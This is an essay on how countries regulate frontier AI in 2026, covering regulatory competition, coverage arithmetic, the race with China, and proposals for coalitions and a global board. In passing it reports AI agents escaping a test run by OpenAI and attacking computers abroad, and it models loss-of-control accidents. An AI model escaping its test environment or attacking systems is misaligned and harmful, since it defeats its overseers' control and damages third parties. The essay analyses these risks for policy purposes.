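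Companies can anticipate the third step, and Lancieri and colleagues think this partly explains why evasion is fairly rare, even among companies with digital products. Moving wastes money if the law will still reach the company. Manus, for example, moved from China to Singapore, but the Chinese government still undid its sale to Meta.

If each government ignores the others, the game ends in no regulation, compliance, a mixture of compliance and evasion, or companies leaving the market. Once governments compete, a country can attract companies by offering loose rules, keep the jobs and tax revenue, and leave other countries with the harm. Ireland drew technology companies with low taxes and light regulation, and Luxembourg and the Netherlands then matched its incentives. Governments can also write rules that favour their own companies.

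The global result depends on how much governments disagree and how much companies gain from selling one product everywhere. Lancieri and colleagues identify four possible results, and all four are partly visible in frontier AI in 2026.

| Result | When it happens | Earlier example | Trace in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several local regimes | Adapting a product is cheap, and governments tolerate some evasion | Consumer protection | China's content rules for chatbots |
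| Harmonisation | Governments find their differences too costly | Competition policy since the 1990s | Similar safety frameworks in the EU and three US states |
| One regime spreads | Companies prefer to follow the strictest rule everywhere | USB-C sockets on iPhones | Perhaps some European testing duties |
| Fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules at any cost | Google and Meta leaving China | Chip controls; products withheld from Europe |

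Lancieri and colleagues predict that AI regulation will be fragmented, with occasional bursts of cooperation. They doubt that Europe will set the world's rules or that governments will agree on common ones, because leading in AI matters too much to each government. The chip controls fit this forecast well, but the similar American and European safety duties fit it less well, since they emerged without a treaty while the two governments were quarrelling over technology.

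The article also predicted that the chip shortage would be easier to solve than the shortage of good training data. At the end of 2026, advanced chips are still scarce enough for governments to fight over them. This makes evasion harder than the article suggests, because a developer looking for a country with loose rules also needs one where it can get tens of thousands of chips.

### How much of the frontier a rule reaches

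Because frontier AI is so concentrated, a rule in the right country reaches most of it without anyone else's help.

A simple equation shows how much this matters:

*E* = *r* × *c* − *d* + *a*

Here *E* is the fall in some risky practice, such as releasing models without adequate tests, as a share of the world total. The rule reaches a share *r* of frontier development and stops a proportion *c* of the practice there. Displacement, *d*, is the part that reappears elsewhere. Adoption, *a*, is the fall in other countries because governments or companies there copy the rule.

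The numbers below are invented. Both countries pass the same law, which halves the risky practice wherever it applies.

| | Country with 70% of development | Country with 2% of development |
|---|---|---|
| Share reached, *r* | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| Change in conduct, *c* | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Direct effect, *r* × *c* | 0.350 | 0.010 |
| Displacement, *d* | 0.050 | 0.006 |
| Adoption elsewhere, *a* | 0.040 | 0.002 |
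| Total effect, *E* | 0.340 | 0.006 |

The large country's law removes 34% of the risky practice worldwide, while the small country's law removes 0.6%. Displacement also cancels more of the direct effect of the small country's law (60%, compared with 14% for the large country's), because a developer with one modest office there can leave easily. The large country's law would achieve nothing only if displacement rose to 0.39, more than half of all the development that country hosts.

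The equation leaves out the cost of the law. A small country pays for its own inspectors and may lose its only AI laboratory, in return for a 0.6% improvement spread over the whole world. It could sensibly refuse to act alone even if it would sign an agreement that bound every country.

A country's rules can also affect developers based elsewhere. If developers apply a European testing rule to the models they sell everywhere, the Union's *r* for that rule could be closer to 0.7 than to 0.02. *r* would be much smaller for a rule about features that developers can switch off for Europeans alone.

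The small country can have far more effect by developing something the large country adopts than through its own law. Suppose its officials invented a better safety test, and the large country's adoption of that test removed another 5% of the risky practice. The gain would be about eight times the total effect of the small country's law.

### Harms that add up and harms set by the least careful

The value of partial coverage also depends on the kind of harm. In a 1983 article, the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low island on which each landowner builds a dyke along his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke and floods everyone, so the other owners gain nothing by building theirs higher. He contrasted this "weakest-link" case with the more familiar one in which contributions add up.

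Some harms from AI shrink as more developers adopt safeguards. If developers covering 70% of the market stop their chatbots from writing fraudulent emails, there will probably be less fraud, even though some criminals will switch to other chatbots. Other harms depend on the least careful developer. A terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one capable model that will provide it, and will look for one. If four developers block such requests and a fifth publishes an equally capable model with weak safeguards, he can still get help from the fifth developer's model.

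Accidents are closer to the harms that add up, because nobody goes looking for the weakest developer. Suppose that five developers each have a 2% chance per year of losing control of a model in a way that does serious damage, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one such accident is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

Now suppose that one country hosts three of the five and its rules cut their risk to 0.5% each. The chance becomes

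1 − 0.98² × 0.995³ ≈ 5.4%

The rules have removed over two-fifths of the danger without reaching the other two developers. These figures are also invented, and real accidents may not be independent, since developers copy one another's methods and mistakes.

One country's rules should therefore help most against accidents and least against deliberate misuse. Yet in 2026 the Commerce Department used its most drastic power against possible misuse of Fable, when a comparable foreign model was available. And no authority had clear power to stop the test from which OpenAI's agents escaped, although an American rule on such tests would have covered most of the companies that run them.

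A rule that covers only some developers can still delay misuse. If the unregulated developers are six months behind, criminals get the most dangerous kind of help about six months later than they otherwise would. Software companies can use that time to repair the vulnerabilities that the new models find. Vaccines and other biological defences take much longer to prepare, so the same delay helps less there.

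### Would American rules hand China the lead?

The most common objection to American regulation is that China would overtake the United States. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with President Trump that AI is a race to be won. Dario Amodei of Anthropic makes a narrower version of the argument. He wants AI development to slow down but rejects a complete pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (quoted in Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026).

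ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind the United States in AI, and that it would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not learn from American companies. On these figures, China's ability to learn from those companies cuts the American lead by about half.

The article compares AI developers behind the frontier to a cyclist riding behind the leader, where there is less wind and keeping up takes less effort. A trailing developer can use distillation, which means training its model on the answers of a stronger one. Chinese developers can also use efficiency gains that American companies have already proven, buy the same training material more cheaply, or read about promising techniques on blogs. Spies may steal secrets or a model's weights.

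When the leading country's developers slow down, their followers have less to copy. If a rule made American companies hold each new model back for six months of extra tests, Chinese developers would wait six months longer for models to learn from, and the gap between the best American and Chinese models might hardly change. ChinaTalk suggests it could even widen. Either outcome depends on most copying happening after release, because a delay would do little to slow a spy already inside the company.

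Limits on American companies' computing power would reduce their lead, but by less than might be expected, because each further improvement in a model takes several times as much compute as the last. If a step in capability takes ten times the compute, a company that gives up half of its compute falls back by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 of a step. Chinese developers are also short of chips, so they would struggle to take advantage. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would reduce the American lead without eliminating it, and that the United States could regulate without waiting for an agreement with China.

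That conclusion seems reasonable for moderate rules, though the estimates behind it are rough. It would not hold for a halt of several years, because Chinese developers could keep studying the models American companies had already released. Once they caught up, they would continue at their own pace.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) sets out principles for legislation that show how a moderate rule might work. According to Common Dreams, a company would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and the government could block models that failed independent tests. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

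A single wait of two to three months would reduce a lead of six or seven months by at most a third to a half, even if Chinese developers did not slow down at all. But the wait would apply to every new generation of models, so four generations would mean eight to twelve months of waiting, which is longer than the whole lead. The real loss should be much smaller, because companies could do other research in the meantime and Chinese developers would have to wait for the new models too. Congress would still be wise to let officials shorten the wait if the gap closed.

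Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. If that is accurate, the company was willing to give up part of its lead without a law requiring it.

Some safety rules would help preserve a lead over China. The theft of a model's weights could erase months of advantage at once, so requiring developers to guard them would serve both safety and competition.

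Even if China gained the lead, the consequences would not be obvious. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities a country has to lead in, by how much and for how long. He doubts that a slightly better model would decide a conflict between two states that also differ in manufacturing, energy, alliances and military logistics. His argument is a good answer to alarm over a gap of a few weeks. It is weaker if AI starts to improve itself quickly, because a small lead could then grow into a large one. But rapid self-improvement would also make the technology harder to control, and careful development would matter more.

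ChinaTalk also expects rules to reduce American companies' revenue, but notes that the lost revenue would not necessarily go to Chinese companies. A bank that had to wait for a new American model could keep using the old one, and might have security reasons to avoid a Chinese replacement.

### Countries without a leading developer

Most governments are in the position of the country with 2%. They can try to influence developers by law, by offering expertise that developers and other governments find useful, or by setting an example. Britain, South Korea, Australia and Canada have combined these approaches in different ways.

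Britain relies on the expertise of its AI Security Institute, which it founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025. The institute tests frontier models, often before release, and developers give it access voluntarily. The Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to put binding rules on the few companies that build the most powerful models, but by December 2026 the government had not introduced a bill to do so.

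The British institute has changed what developers do. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had restructured its safeguards because testers from the British and American institutes had found weaknesses in them. This is better evidence of leverage than most small countries have, although Anthropic had invited the testers and presumably wanted to find the weaknesses. The institute also publishes its testing software for anyone to use.

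In Hirshleifer's third case, the "best shot", the single best effort determines the result for everyone. Developing a good test for AI models fits this case. Once British researchers have worked out how to check whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, other governments and developers can use the same method, so Britain's small share of the world's AI development does not matter.

Britain could do more by law than most countries of its size because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A British law on internal testing would cover a large part of Google's AI research. But Google could move projects to its staff in California, and the risk of such moves makes medium-sized countries hesitate to regulate. Voluntary testing avoids this problem because developers can decline it without moving work abroad. The developers with the worst safeguards, however, have the most reason to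 decline.

South Korea regulates AI by law, but the maximum fine under its AI Basic Act is 30 million won (about $20,000), a negligible sum for a frontier developer. The government also promised not to collect fines for at least the first year.

The act may be more useful as an example, because it shows other Asian governments that a country can adopt a general AI law without following the European one in detail. South Korea also has leverage that the act doesn't use, because two of its companies make most of the fast memory in AI chips. The government could in theory make safety a condition of supply, but that would hurt the country's own exporters and anger the US government, and there is no sign that it has considered this.

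Australia decided in December 2025 to rely mainly on existing laws instead of writing compulsory rules for high-risk AI. It has questioned OpenAI over the breach of a portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. A government relying on existing laws can ask a foreign company involved in an incident on its territory for an explanation, and can use its privacy and computer crime laws if the facts support a case. A company that wants to keep selling to Australians has a reason to answer. But these powers apply after an incident, and they give Australia no say in how a developer in San Francisco tests its next model.

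Canada has tried regulation, public expertise and funding for safer AI. Its general AI bill died in 2025, and its AI minister, Evan Solomon, now points to planned rules on chatbots. The government has been more willing to fund expertise than to regulate. It gave its AI Safety Institute 50 million Canadian dollars in the recent national AI strategy, and it joined Germany in promising up to 300 million to LawZero, a nonprofit where Yoshua Bengio is trying to build a safer kind of AI, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). Bengio is unlikely to succeed, but if he did, any developer could use the result, though developers would do so only if it performed about as well as their own designs.

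### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Canada's most ambitious idea is a global "technology stability" board that other countries would join. Prime Minister Mark Carney called for it in September 2026, with the Financial Stability Board as the model. The G20, a group of large economies, set up that board in 2009 to monitor risks to the world's financial system and recommend how governments should respond.

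Solomon described a more active body that would evaluate AI models before release to make sure they do what they are supposed to. He said he had discussed it with his counterparts in the G7 group of rich democracies (Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). By 3 December he was calling the board urgent, days after an apparent cyberattack on Canadian government systems that affected at least 4,600 people and organisations. But he did not say directly whether it would be created, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

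A Technology Stability Board that only monitors and recommends could start with whichever governments are interested, but one that tests unreleased models would need access that only the developers or their home governments can provide. The Financial Stability Board cannot enforce its recommendations, but its members include the governments that supervise the world's largest banks. Without the United States and China, a Technology Stability Board would lack the home governments of the largest AI developers.

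The board could still let several governments share the cost of testing staff, who are expensive and hard to find, and a developer might prefer one joint test to ten national ones. The board could also collect incident reports, so that a government whose systems were attacked could learn whether the same agents had appeared elsewhere.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, criticised Amodei's request for looser antitrust rules, CityNews reports. He objected to letting a few Silicon Valley companies set the standard and "pull up the ladder behind them", and called for wider participation. Cohere competes with Anthropic, but his concern applies to any testing board. If tests cost every company the same, they burden small companies most, so the board should test only the most capable models.

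### Coalitions

A group of countries can have leverage that none of its members has alone. Suppose complying with a testing rule costs a developer €300 million a year, and the developer earns €100 million a year in profit from each of six countries. If only one country adopts the rule, the developer loses less by leaving than by complying. If all six adopt it, one set of tests satisfies them all. Leaving would then lose the developer €600 million a year, so it complies.

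This works only if the six rules are the same and each government is prepared to lose the product. A developer can weaken the group by offering one member a data centre in return for an exemption. The US government can do the same with tariffs. Countries that depend heavily on American trade or military protection, such as Canada and South Korea, would face such pressure first.

CERRE, the Brussels think tank, recommends that the European Union work with "middle powers" such as Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore to form an alternative to the American and Chinese models. It thinks these countries are too constrained to match the United States or China, because foreign companies hold most of the private power over AI. They also tend to prefer international agreements and non-binding rules. Under CERRE's plan, the group would combine moderate state control with competition policy that spreads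 power among more companies. Amazon and Microsoft were among its members that supported the project, though CERRE says they are not responsible for its content.

More competition would make these countries less dependent on any one supplier, but it could increase catastrophic risk. Each additional company that can build a frontier model adds another chance of an accident and another possible source of help for terrorists. CERRE itself notes that governments find it harder to monitor the industry when there are many companies. A coalition could reduce this conflict by encouraging competition among companies that build products on existing models, while keeping strict rules for the few that train the most powerful ones.

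The United States is building its own coalition. It wants to turn Pax Silica, an alliance around the AI supply chain, into a wider economic security pact, and planned to have members endorse the pact in San Francisco on 15 November. EU countries raised concerns about vague definitions, the term "superintelligence" and their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). Lancieri and colleagues had predicted blocs like this, in which the United States and Europe would cooperate partly to isolate China. So far, the two sides have cooperated more easily on keeping chips from China than on rules for their own developers.

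### The push for a global agreement

On 22 September, 20 countries, including Canada, Germany, Norway, Ireland, Finland, South Africa and Turkey, issued a joint statement at the United Nations on the risks of frontier AI. They proposed exploring an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call governments together when models cross capability thresholds. On the same day, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

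None of the signatories that Karadeglija names has a leading frontier developer. This makes signing easy, because the burden would fall mainly on other countries' companies. It also limits what the signatories can achieve, because an institution cannot verify what happens in an American data centre without American permission.

Trump repeated his position at talks with President Xi in Shenzhen in November, warning that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Xi risked little by saying this while the United States was rejecting global regulation, so his words are weak evidence that China would accept inspectors in its own laboratories.

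The European Union renewed its push for an agreement after the American midterm elections. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that officials in Brussels hope a weakened Trump and public anger at technology companies will make one more likely. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen sees the new Congress as a possible partner for talks, but expects progress to be slow. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen is pursuing an agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

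Congress can help less with a treaty than with a domestic law. The president negotiates treaties, and two thirds of the Senate must approve them, a larger share than the Democrats will have. Congress could more realistically pass testing and reporting duties that resemble the European ones, although Trump could veto them. If these became law, the United States and the EU could recognise each other's tests without a treaty, and their combined rules would cover nearly every leading developer outside China.

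European ministers want an agreement for different reasons. Bede's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026) reports that on 1 December Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, called for an agreement and said that AI could bring great benefits but also serious risks for humanity. UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* reports that he wanted the Union to take a common position, and that Hungary had earlier proposed placing outside evaluators in the laboratories developing advanced models. Estonia's minister was worried about propaganda and autonomous weapons. Germany's minister said that Europe needed to catch up with the leading developers, which would be harder under an agreement that slowed everyone down.

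Lancieri and colleagues thought that broad harmonisation would require a growing consensus that AI threatens humanity enough to justify safeguards like those on nuclear weapons. The accidents of 2026 brought some governments closer to that view, but not the US government. The United States hosts more frontier AI development than all other countries combined.

A narrower agreement is more likely to work. Governments could promise to warn one another when an AI agent escapes and attacks computers abroad, or to make developers protect their model weights from theft. Each government would gain from these measures even if some of the others cheated, which is not true of an agreement to slow down. Neither measure requires a government to believe that AI could end humanity or to let foreign inspectors into its companies.

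EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI at an informal meeting in Dublin, where they heard from Geoffrey Hinton and the head of Mistral AI. They will return to the subject on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. Much of the reported discussion was about investment, including an estimated €500 billion for European technology. If Europe used that money to build its own frontier developer, it would gain the power a home government has over a developer, and also the reasons to protect it.
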